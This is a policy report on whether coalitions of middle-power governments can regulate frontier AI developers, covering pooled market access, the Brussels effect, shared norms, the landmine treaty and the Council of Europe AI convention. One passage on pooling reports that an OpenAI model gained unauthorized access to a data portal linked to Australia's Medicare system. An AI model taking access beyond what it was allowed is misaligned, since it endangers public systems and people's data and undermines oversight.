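# Coalitions of middle-power regulators and their power over frontier AI developers

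## Who builds frontier AI and who regulates it from outside

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, and almost all frontier developers are in the United States or China. Many other governments write rules for these companies' products, including the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and Australia. A developer that finds one of their laws too burdensome can, in principle, leave that market and keep selling elsewhere. The argument for these governments acting together is that a company willing to leave Canada or Australia alone might not be able to leave all of these markets at once.

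The concentration is mostly due to cost. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through specialized chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), for weeks or months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15 percent, with Germany, Japan and France far behind. It also found that by the end of that year five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of all AI computing power, up from 63 percent in early 2024. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the same five may spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. The EU's program for large AI data centers, which opened for bids in July, offers up to 10 billion euros of public money and aims to attract 20 billion more from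 private investors.

China is in the leading group even though its recorded private investment in 2025 was $12.4 billion, about a twenty-third of the American figure. That count leaves out much state funding. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, reported that the best American models led the best Chinese ones by less than three percentage points.

A state that hosts a frontier developer can act before a model exists. It can require a license for a large training run, send inspectors into the laboratory or forbid the export of the finished model. Every other state encounters the model only after training has settled most of what it can do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual imagery of children: the developer's choice of training data and safety tuning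 decides whether a model can produce it, and the material can then appear wherever the model is used. The paper describes the outside state as governing models made "by companies it cannot license or tax." No outside government can license the training, but the claim about tax goes too far. Britain taxes the revenue of large search, social-media and marketplace companies, most of them American, and has kept that tax despite pressure from Washington, as Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) points out.

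### What counts as a middle power

The term "middle power" comes from the study of international relations, where scholars have never agreed on its definition. Some define it by military and economic weight, others by regional influence or by how a country behaves in international bodies. Even Canada's description of itself as a middle power is disputed. Kirton (2026) argues in *Carney's Canada Is a Principal Power in a G7-Centred World* that it ranks higher.

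Writers on AI use the term "middle power" more narrowly. Chatham House, a London think tank, applies it to countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how others develop, deploy and govern it. Schwab and colleagues define a middle power by its position. It hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate at the point where a model is made, but its market, regional influence or rules give it some hold over how companies deploy models and what they must demonstrate. They rejected an older usage that covered only the most advanced economies because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers, and Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several G7 members. This report uses the positional definition because position matters more than wealth in determining who can bind whom.

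Schwab and colleagues count a country as hosting a frontier developer if any developer headquartered there has trained a model using at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier models. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. It presumes that a GPAI model carries "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. A European or Canadian company could therefore have to meet the EU's stricter requirements even if its home country doesn't count as hosting a frontier developer.

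France and Canada are in roughly that situation. Mistral, in Paris, and Cohere, in Toronto, both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates suggest that neither had crossed California's threshold by July 2026. According to Brookings, Mistral also relies increasingly on two American companies, Nvidia for chips and Microsoft for financing and customers.

Britain is harder to classify. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, so a literal reading of the headquarters test would make Britain a frontier-developer state. Schwab and colleagues count it as a middle power anyway, which seems right because DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is in California and has final control over the laboratory's budget, chips and releases. British courts have jurisdiction over hundreds of DeepMind's researchers, but it is not clear that this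 gives Britain much influence. When the prime minister, Andy Burnham, questioned AI leaders about the risks in November 2026, he spoke to DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, and to the head of Anthropic, a Californian company, on the same day.

The EU belongs with the middle powers by position, because it too hosts no frontier developer. It has by far the largest market of any candidate member and the most developed binding law, so a coalition without it would be much weaker. Some analysts keep it separate because it is a bloc of 27 states with its own legislature. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels research center whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, uses "middle powers" for Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and others, and recommends that the EU build a "countermodel" in partnership with them.

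### How a state reaches a company abroad

The most familiar way to regulate AI from outside is a market-access condition, a requirement that a company must meet to sell or offer its product in a jurisdiction, wherever the company is based. The AI Act works this way. Australia is considering a similar approach, modelled on its social-media rules, according to the Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media*. Such conditions rely on the threat of shutting a seller out of the market, so they do little against an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission.

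When a company has offices, staff, bank accounts or data centers in a country, that country's authorities can also demand documents, impose fines and regulate the buildings. A British cyber security bill would cover data centers and require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Competition law also relies on a company's local presence, but for a different purpose. CERRE distinguishes a state's direct control over AI from its indirect influence over how much power a few private companies hold, and competition cases are the main tool for the latter.

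Governments also buy AI, and can require test results or incident reports in their contracts. So far they have not bought very much. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts European public contracts for AI at about $3.7 billion from 2013 to 2024, including $1.6 billion from Britain. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. Public buying is growing fast (Britain committed $454 million in 2024), but at this size a purchasing rule can set an example while putting little pressure on developers.

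The remaining source of leverage is control over what developers need. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors use, and many of the materials. A step in the supply chain is a chokepoint if so few suppliers control it that they could stop the whole chain. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, considers such leverage valuable in almost every future he examines. Brookings advises against using it as pressure, arguing that this would invite the confrontation that middle powers should want to avoid. American export rules also cover some chipmaking equipment built abroad with American technology, so the suppliers' own governments do not have sole control over it.

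### Three levels of binding

The statement that a government "binds" a developer can have any of three meanings, and people arguing about middle powers often shift between them.

At level one, a duty exists in law. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk.

At level two, a regulator can enforce the duty against a company abroad. Under the AI Act, the duty applied a year before the European Commission's power to fine such providers, which was to begin in August 2026. Fines could reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. CERRE points out that a state has control only when it is both able and willing to exercise it, and a regulator that never dares to impose a fine leaves a company about as free as one that lacks the power to.

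At level three, the company changes how it trains, tests or releases its models. The United States reached this level in June 2026, when an export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users.

A government can reach level three without passing through the other two. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Anthropic's claims about the hacking abilities of its new Mythos model, according to a speech by the technology secretary (Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*). No British law required Anthropic to submit to an evaluation, and Schwab and colleagues found no such duty on model developers in any of the jurisdictions they studied outside the EU. Conversely, a company sometimes responds to a legal duty by producing new paperwork and releasing the same model as before.

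### Forms a coalition can take

Governments that want to act together can choose among several arrangements, which differ in what they can do to a company.

A treaty binds the states that ratify it. It affects developers only through the national laws those states already have or then pass, so a loosely worded treaty may not change what developers have to do. The existing AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024.

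States can also pass matching laws without a treaty. Age limits for social media are spreading this way. Australia legislated first, and in June 2026 Britain adopted a ban for under-16s that goes further than Australia's. Each law has its own regulator and penalties, so it can be enforced from the start. But the states have made no commitments to each other, and any of them can rewrite its law under pressure.

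Under mutual recognition, a test or report that one regulator accepts counts for the others. This helps developers, who run one evaluation instead of ten, and countries that have no testing laboratory of their own. It works only if the members all require tests, and roughly the same ones.

In a joint investigation, two or more authorities share evidence and staff to investigate one company, and each then reaches its own decision under its own law. Privacy, consumer and competition authorities can open these investigations under their existing powers, without new legislation.

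The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain chairs, is looser than any of these arrangements. It links government technical institutes that study and test models. It cannot order a company to do anything, but regulators in any other arrangement need the methods its members develop. Some practitioners expect more from it. In a view that Schwab and colleagues call "convergence through practice," voluntary commitments gradually become shared assessments and common standards, until the market expects them and they work much like regulation.

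### Why the idea gained ground in 2026

On January 20, 2026, the Canadian prime minister told the World Economic Forum that the rules-based international order was over. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) said that great powers now use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons, and that a smaller country negotiating alone with one of them does so "from weakness," competing with its peers to be the most accommodating. He proposed "variable geometry," meaning different coalitions for different issues. In his only sentence on AI, he said Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies to avoid having to choose "between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (the companies that own the largest data centers). He did not mention regulating developers, but his argument easily extends to it, since a regulator facing a frontier developer alone is in much the same position as the smaller country he described.

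Internationale Politik's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026) called the speech by far the best account by any Western head of government of how middle powers could proceed, but asked for more realism and honesty. Many who adopted the speech's language had aims other than regulation. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defense institute RUSI, borrowed the line about hegemons and hyperscalers to argue that Britain and Canada should put AI to use faster. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) presents sharing sovereignty with other countries as one of four strategies, along with specializing in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, and hedging by using AI from several countries. A government that aligns with Washington has an obvious reason to stay out of a coalition aimed at American companies.

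The issue became somewhat more urgent when the June directive cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models, leaving governments "scrambling to respond," in Winter-Levy's words. In September, 21 countries, including the Netherlands but not the United States or China, called for stronger international oversight of the most powerful AI systems, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026).

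Britain has since been the most active government and the most ambivalent. Burnham wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which humans keep control of AI, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts can check their work, and the technology is kept from bad actors. He has offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute. The government puts this agreement ahead of a British AI law, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). But the United States and China both belong to the G20, and Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks the plan needs both of them. A compact that included them would not be a coalition of outsiders. President Trump rejects global AI rules, and Britain is building an AI defense partnership with his administration,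 as Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'*.

There are four positions on whether such a coalition could work. Some people want members to pool access to their markets and make safety duties a condition of entry. Others rely on shared norms, with the Council of Europe's convention as the legal basis. Skeptics such as the policy analyst Anton Leicht doubt that outside regulators can bind frontier developers, and think these regulators should instead govern how people and companies use the models. A fourth group looks for leverage other than market access, mainly in the supply of chips and chipmaking machines.

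## The case for pooling access to markets

Supporters of pooling concede that a middle power acting alone is in a weak position. An essay published on November 24, 2026 by the Lowy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank in Sydney, argues that an AI company might be "very willing to wave away one country's concerns" but would struggle to dismiss those of entire blocs. National access conditions and local planning permission for data centers give governments some leverage, but according to the essay, they matter little in isolation.

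Policy advisers and advocates made a similar diagnosis in June 2026, at a meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa. They were discussing the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, which could not name most speakers under the meeting's rules, one adviser said Canada needed a coalition because if Prime Minister Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen." Others imagined a new authority over AI companies, separate from the United States and China. BetaKit does not explain how this authority would make companies obey, but control over market access is one possible way.

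An advocate at the same meeting, recently back from California, said some people working on frontier models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate" because they did not trust the American government to act in good faith. The report is anonymous and secondhand, and the number of employees is unknown. If it is accurate, some people inside the companies would welcome a foreign law that gave them a reason to slow down, though they probably don't decide whether their company leaves a market.

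### How pooling is supposed to work

Countries that adopt a rule together put more of a developer's revenue at stake than any one of them could alone. Suppose a safety rule costs a developer $300 million a year to meet, and ten countries each bring it $60 million a year in profit (these figures are invented). If one country adopts the rule, the company is $240 million a year better off leaving. If all ten adopt it, leaving costs $600 million a year and complying costs $300 million, so the company stays. The company would also weigh expected growth, and according to the Lowy Institute's November essay, AI companies are betting on wealthy markets like Australia's for much of theirs.

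Competition between developers strengthens this step. CERRE finds that private power in AI is more contested than policy debates usually assume, and that companies have strong incentives to compete. A company that leaves one small country gives its rivals a few customers, but one that leaves ten countries at once gives a large and fairly secure business to any rival willing to comply.

The arithmetic works only if the company pays the $300 million once. If ten countries passed ten different laws, each requiring its own $300 million worth of tests and paperwork, the company would have a separate reason to leave each country. So a coalition depends at least as much on having uniform rules as on how many members it has. Developers also want uniform rules, and governments can offer them. According to a Brookings commentary on the G7 and AI standards, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,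 urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter." The companies proposed a common body to set standards, but they wanted the United States to lead it. BetaKit, citing CNBC, writes that Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition. A uniform rule from Washington would give developers the same savings, but middle powers would have much less say in it.

Pooling should also make regulators more competent. Few governments employ people who can test a frontier model, and a company can easily overwhelm a small agency with technical claims that nobody there can check. Members that share staff and test results would each need fewer specialists. They would also learn about failures sooner. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gained unauthorized access in June 2026 to a data portal linked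 to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and that the government ordered a review in September after OpenAI reported the breach. Under a shared reporting system, every other member's regulators would also have received OpenAI's report and could have checked their own systems.

Some of this cooperation could begin under existing law. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a progressive research institute, points out that consumer law already covers deceptive chatbots, competition law covers the concentration of cloud computing, and purchasing rules can require that governments be able to audit what they buy. In its view, middle powers lack the will to use these tools and the coordination to make them effective.

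The same institute provides the best evidence for the last step, that a coalition stops companies from playing one government off against another. It describes a survey of industry submissions to American trade negotiators, which found 260 complaints from ten technology lobby groups about rules in more than 40 countries. Canada, Brazil and the EU were among the main targets. The complaints are mostly about limits on moving data across borders, followed by digital services taxes and cloud rules, so they concern AI safety only indirectly. But they show the method of labelling each rule a trade barrier and pressing each government separately to remove it.

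A coalition can make a more believable threat in that bargaining than one country can alone, because carrying it out would hurt each member less. If Australia alone loses access to a model, Australian firms fall behind Canadian and Japanese competitors that still have it. If all three countries lose access together, their firms all fall behind American ones, but none gains on the others.

The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance*, an essay of September 3, 2026, suggests using trade agreements to hold such a coalition together. It starts from a digital agreement between Singapore and Australia that has binding provisions on data flows but treats AI only as an area for formal cooperation. It proposes making the AI provisions binding too, then copying the structure into larger pacts such as the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific Rim countries and Britain. It cites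 the EU's AI Act as a sign that a few like-minded states can legislate faster than the whole world can agree.

Trade agreements bind only the governments that sign them, and the United States does not belong to the CPTPP, so the proposal would put little direct pressure on OpenAI or Google. It could still deter members from abandoning the common rules, which is valuable in itself. The essay also concedes that blocs with different standards could create compliance hurdles for developers. This is a serious difficulty for pooling, because separate Southeast Asian, Pacific and European rulebooks would bring back the repeated costs that the coalition was meant to remove.

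### The Brussels effect as a model

The precedent that supporters have in mind is the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU because companies find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the effect and set out five conditions for it, most fully in her 2020 book *The Brussels Effect*:

- **Market size.** The jurisdiction has enough customers that leaving would hurt.
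- **Regulatory capacity.** Its officials have the expertise and legal powers to enforce what they write.
- **Strict standards.** It is willing to demand more than other governments do. A company that meets the strictest rule can usually sell everywhere else too.
- **Inelastic targets.** The rule applies to something that cannot easily move out of reach. Consumers mostly stay where they are, while capital can leave.
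- **Non-divisibility.** The company cannot make one version for the strict market and another for everyone else, or cannot do so cheaply.

Each new member enlarges the coalition's combined market, and members can share laboratories and investigators that most of them could not afford alone.

Pooling market access does little for inelasticity, the condition that companies cannot escape a rule by moving the regulated activity elsewhere. A rule on selling AI already meets this condition, since a company cannot move its Australian customers to another country. A rule on where companies train their models would not meet it, because they can train in another country.

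Pooling market access could make rules stricter or weaker. Ten governments that must agree on a text tend to settle near what the least willing of them will accept. Bradford (2026) argues in *Comment la technologie redessine l’ordre mondial* that governments have the means to constrain technology companies and that the open question is whether they are prepared to use them. She notes that even the EU is now simplifying its AI rules to make its economy more competitive.

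Whether a developer can comply with a rule in one country only depends mainly on the technology and on how governments write the rule. A developer can switch on a filter for users in one country and leave it off elsewhere. It cannot so easily remove dangerous material from the training data for Canadian users only, since that would mean training a second model. Even the skeptic Anton Leicht accepts this part of the mechanism, writing in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that when a company must change how it develops a model to enter a vital market, the entry condition is in effect a rule about development. A larger coalition might help a little, because a looser version for the remaining customers would earn less. But those customers include the Americans, so it could still pay for itself.

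Bradford's example from AI is OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the company might not offer its products in the EU because of the regulatory burden, then withdrew the threat a few days later. She takes this to mean that OpenAI is independent only in that it can stay out of markets whose rules it dislikes. The episode is good evidence that the European market was too valuable to abandon, but weaker evidence that OpenAI then built its models differently. We can learn little from it about a coalition without the EU.

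Even if the EU can hold OpenAI to its rules on its own, the other members probably still help by protecting it. A Commission that enforces its rules alone is the only target for retaliation and has to justify the rules alone to European businesses. If the same rules also apply in Tokyo, London and Ottawa, the Commission can deny that it is singling anyone out. The smaller members gain more obviously, because once a company has paid to meet the EU's rule, meeting an identical Canadian rule costs it almost nothing.

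### What governments have endorsed

Governments have so far described access to their own markets as conditional, without offering to pool it. Australia has been among the most explicit. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced in November that AI companies operating in the country would face mandatory safeguards. Foreign Minister Penny Wong then told parliament that Australia welcomed frontier AI on "terms that work for all Australians" and would work with partners so that the race did not reward "speed over prudence," according to Xinhua's *AI transforming foundations of global power* (2026).

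In his July speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese said that Australia could "set the terms," resting his case on AI's need for land, energy and computing power rather than on Australia's customers. Lawyers at the firm Clayton Utz nonetheless took the speech as a signal that access to the Australian market would come with conditions (Mansour, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *From Principles to Power Points*). Albanese also made a domestic version of the pooling argument, warning that if Australia approached the global market as "a disparate collection of states and councils," others would write the rules. He did not extend the argument to Australia's peers, beyond promising to consult trading partners. He also wants to attract investment from frontier developers, which puts Australia in competition with the countries it would need as allies.

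The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives goes further than any of these ministers. It wants middle powers to attach binding commitments to market access, research collaboration and shared resources, and to put similar conditions in trade agreements. But neither the Centre's proposal nor the Lowy essays include draft rules. For pooling to work, members would need a common rulebook with at least four parts, which governments have endorsed to very different degrees.

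A common threshold would settle which models the rules cover. The AI Act already has one, based on the amount of computing used in training, and other members could adopt it. Australia's planned standards would apply to frontier AI companies operating in the country, and its parliament will have to define which companies those are. If it chose a different threshold from the AI Act's, the same model might be covered in one jurisdiction and exempt in the other.

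Under a shared incident-reporting system, a company would report a serious failure to one regulator and the others would receive the report too. Mandatory reporting has wide support. The EU's law and Australia's plan require companies to report serious incidents, as would the Manchester Compact. But each national requirement directs companies to report to the authority that imposed it. Wong came closest to endorsing a shared system in a speech, with one sentence calling for countries to cooperate "when things go wrong."

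Shared evaluations would require mutual recognition of tests. Britain's offer of its AI Security Institute's expertise and Australia's plan for independent evaluators both fit such a system, but neither commits the government to accept another country's findings in place of its own. A country that relied on a foreign testing laboratory would have to trust it to report unfavourable results about a company that the laboratory's own government might be trying to attract.

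Joint penalties have the least support. The EU's fines and those Australia plans apply only to breaches of their own laws, and courts would probably resist punishing a company for what it did elsewhere. A more modest version would require members to open their own cases once one of them had found a breach, using the evidence it had gathered. Without some such arrangement, a company that accepted the common rule could still defy the weakest regulator and treat the occasional fine as a business expense.

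CERRE's proposal for a European "countermodel" with the middle powers is milder than the whole package. It would build on shared policy priorities and combine moderate state control with stronger competition, partly because middle powers tend to favor soft law. Some likely members, such as Canada, still have far to go. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives notes that Ottawa presents itself as an anchor for a middle-power alternative but has no functioning AI law to align with those of other countries.

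### What would have to be true

For pooling to bind a developer, the profit it expects from the members' markets must exceed what it would lose by following their rules, including through any punishment from its home government for complying. The members' laws can differ in wording, but the same tests and reports must satisfy all of them. A developer that leaves must also lose its sales there. If customers can keep buying the model through a foreign reseller, it loses much less. The rules must also cover things that the developer cannot change for one region alone, or it will comply inside the coalition and carry on as before elsewhere.

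The members also have to refuse separate deals. In the invented example above, ten equal markets are worth $600 million together and the rule costs $300 million, so the company still gains by complying if four members exempt it. If a fifth does too, it gains nothing. Real markets are far from equal. If the EU brought in more than half of the profit, as it well might, the company in this example would need a separate deal only with the EU.

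## The case for shared norms and the Council of Europe convention

Some supporters of a coalition do not expect it to threaten anyone, so the sums in that example matter less to them. They think a coalition's influence comes mainly from shared expectations, public reporting and reputation. This kind of influence, called norm weight, works without the threat of exclusion from a market. A developer may not want to be the only large company without a published safety policy, even if no government would ban its models for lacking one. Separate deals also do less damage to norm weight, because the other members' expectations stay the same.

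### How a norm hardens

The idea of "convergence through practice" comes from Cyrus Hodes, the founder of AI Safety Connect, which holds meetings around the international AI summits. In Schwab and colleagues' summary, Hodes argues that governments fail to coordinate for structural reasons and that the slow hardening of voluntary commitments is the most realistic way forward. He is not especially confident about it, and in *Who Governs AI When the World Is Divided* he asks whether the summits and declarations are building anything durable or whether rivalry between the United States and China is hollowing them out.

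In outline, governments and companies first agree on terms, and companies then make promises in those terms. Someone asks all the companies the same questions, and standards bodies write down the common answers. Eventually buyers, insurers and courts treat those answers as ordinary care. A court hearing a negligence claim can look at what comparable companies do, so a developer that skipped a test all its competitors run might lose the case even if no statute required it.

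Shared norms have already begun to form around the definition of AI. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries with no power over any company, revised its definition of an "AI system" in November 2023. The Council of Europe copied it into its AI convention the following year, and the EU's AI Act uses a very similar one. So developers face roughly the same test in many countries for whether a product counts as AI.

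Safety frameworks have gone further. In May 2024 South Korea and Britain hosted a summit in Seoul at which 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to publish their plans for managing the most severe risks. The next year California, where most American frontier developers have their headquarters, passed a law on frontier models that requires the largest developers to publish such a plan. The two middle powers helped to spread the practice, but it is hard to tell how much credit they deserve, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks in 2023. The law also depended on California's legislators, whom no coalition of outsiders controls.

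Supporters differ on how much members must agree on. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) takes up a Costa Rican proposal for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Governments would agree on shared terminology, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, incident reports that each other's systems can process, and methods for testing models in several languages. The paper argues that these technical measures are possible even as geopolitical tensions rise, and that Britain is well placed to rally middle powers behind them.

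The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, proposes a less demanding approach it calls functional equivalence. A government would no longer require its partners to copy its rules, and would check only whether their mechanisms protect people equally well. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* similarly argues that AI governance can stay coherent without its instruments converging, as long as they connect well. This approach makes agreement between governments easier, but it may not save a developer much unless governments also recognize each other's tests.

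Another argument is that middle powers can act as certifiers. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), outsiders cannot see into AI models well enough to judge them directly, so oversight shifts to certificates, audits and compliance procedures, and authority shifts to whoever runs them. The United States and China cannot credibly check each other's claims, which leaves room for a technically capable third country that both find acceptable. The paper compares South Korea, Singapore and India and finds that they use their position to gain influence by delaying and hedging, aligning selectively with larger powers, and mediating between rival sets of norms. Only mediation looks like coalition work. A country that delays and hedges is keeping its own options open, which could make it an unreliable partner.

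### The landmine treaty

The standard example of a norm made without the great powers is the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines. Talks at the United Nations had stalled because they required consensus. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of the following year to sign a complete ban. The United States joined the final negotiations in Oslo but withdrew when the other governments refused its requests for exceptions, including one for Korea. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not.

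The treaty forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer the mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land, and they must report on their progress every year. Although the treaty has no penalties, members have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines.

States outside the treaty also changed their practices, though less. The United States has bought no new antipersonnel mines since 1997 and has hardly used any since the 1991 Gulf War. In 2014 President Obama restricted their use to the Korean peninsula. Russia, China, India, Israel and South Korea announced limits on exports, and the legal trade almost disappeared. Several of these steps came before the treaty, including an American ban on exports in 1992. They are better evidence that the campaign against mines, which had been running since the early 1990s, influenced these states than that the treaty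 itself did.

The campaign also reached private companies in a country that never joined, which is closer to what a coalition on AI would need. In 1997 Human Rights Watch identified 47 American companies that had made mines or parts for them and asked each to give up the business. Seventeen agreed, including Motorola. Agreeing probably cost them little, because the Pentagon was buying few mines by then.

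The norm against antipersonnel mines has been weakest where governments thought they needed them. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022. President Trump lifted Obama's restriction in 2020. President Biden restored it in 2022, but in 2024 he sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty.

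This bodes poorly for AI, because many generals regarded antipersonnel mines as a minor weapon by the 1990s, whereas the American and Chinese governments treat frontier AI as a major source of national power. A ban on an object is also easier to check than a duty to manage risk well. The closest present-day parallel is a series of summits on military AI led by the Netherlands and South Korea, which produced voluntary principles and practical tools in 2026. JIIA's *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), from a Japanese foreign-policy institute, finds the summits useful for trying out safeguards that remain stalled in formal UN bodies, but concludes that the absence of major powers limits the summits' influence.

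### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe is an organization of 46 countries, separate from the EU and best known for the European Court of Human Rights. Supporters of its AI convention can point to two earlier Council treaties that began in Europe and spread. The 1981 convention on personal data has members on several continents and shaped later privacy law, and 76 states belong to the convention on cybercrime. The AI convention opened for signature in Vilnius on September 5, 2024. It directly protects only human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the three interests named in its full title.

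Unlike the mine ban, this treaty had a great power among its drafters. The United States helped write it, as did ten other countries from outside the Council of Europe, including Canada, Japan, Australia and several Latin American states.

Every duty in the Council of Europe (2024) convention falls on governments. Typically, each party must "adopt or maintain" measures toward a goal such as transparency, accountability or privacy. According to the accompanying explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), a party may therefore rely on laws it already has. Guidance and other measures without legal force can also count.

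Article 3 of the convention divides AI activities by who carries them out. Paragraph 1(a) requires parties to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. A frontier developer that runs a service for a ministry under contract therefore falls under this stricter rule, at least for that service.

Paragraph 1(b) covers everything else that companies do, and it is much looser. A party must "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures." It has to declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change that choice at any time. According to the Council of Europe, the other measures may be voluntary, so a government could meet its binding obligation with a voluntary code of conduct. The drafters expected governments that chose this route to move beyond it as their regulation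 of companies developed, and the case for shared norms relies on the same kind of expectation.

According to press reports during the negotiations, the United States pushed for a treaty that would cover companies only where a government chose to include them. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* also attributes the treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the convention "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors," according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. The negotiators accommodated American objections and won a US signature, which the mine ban's negotiators had lost by refusing the exceptions the United States wanted. The United States has not ratified the AI convention.

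The convention does not cover national defense. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, whoever carries them out, so they can exempt a developer's work for an intelligence agency. The convention still covers the same model's other uses.

The exemption for research matters more for frontier models. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use," unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exempts most laboratory work before release. Once a system is released, it should in principle comply, including in its design. Neither the article nor its official commentary settles whether a model counts as available when only the developer's own staff use it.

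Article 16, on risk management, is the part of the convention closest to frontier safety policy. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks throughout a system's life. The measures must include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate," testing before first use and after significant changes. The Council of Europe suggests that testing could involve giving independent auditors access to parts of a system. Parties must also assess whether they need a moratorium or ban on certain uses, but each decides for itself which uses are incompatible with human rights. The article has no separate category for general-purpose models and no threshold based on computing power.

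When an AI system significantly affects someone's human rights, Article 14 of the convention requires that the person can get enough information to contest a decision that relied on the system, and can complain to an authority. In practice, this would mostly apply to organizations that use AI, such as welfare offices or banks, though the developer might have to supply documents.

Representatives of the parties would meet as the Conference of the Parties to compare experience, interpret the text and propose amendments. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about both public bodies and companies. The conference has no fixed schedule, and its recommendations are not binding. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and the convention creates no court or penalties. A party can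 leave on little more than three months' notice.

The reporting requirement is probably the most valuable part of the convention for supporters of shared norms. A government that had chosen "other appropriate measures" would regularly have to explain them to its peers. Under Article 25, parties also exchange information about risks that arise in research and in the private sector, which partly makes up for the research exemption.

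### Who has joined

The convention is not in force. No one had ratified it by 2025, when some websites say it took effect. The entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification on October 23, 2026. The Council of Europe (2026) also counted 21 signatories when Albania signed on June 15.

Only the EU has ratified the convention. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU then ratified it on May 15, 2026, at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

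The convention takes effect after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts toward the five but not the three because it is not a member state, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states. A waiting period of at least three months follows the fifth ratification, so if that ratification comes after October 23, the convention could not take effect before February 2027.

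| Jurisdiction | Helped draft it | Signed | Ratified | Declared method for private companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | September 2024 | May 2026 | Applies the convention's principles through the AI Act |
| Britain | Yes | September 2024 | No | None yet |
| United States | Yes | September 2024 | No | None yet |
| Canada | Yes | February 2025 | No | None yet |
| Japan | Yes | February 2025 | No | None yet |
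| Australia | Yes | No | No | None |
| Brazil | No | No | No | None |
| South Korea | No | No | No | None |

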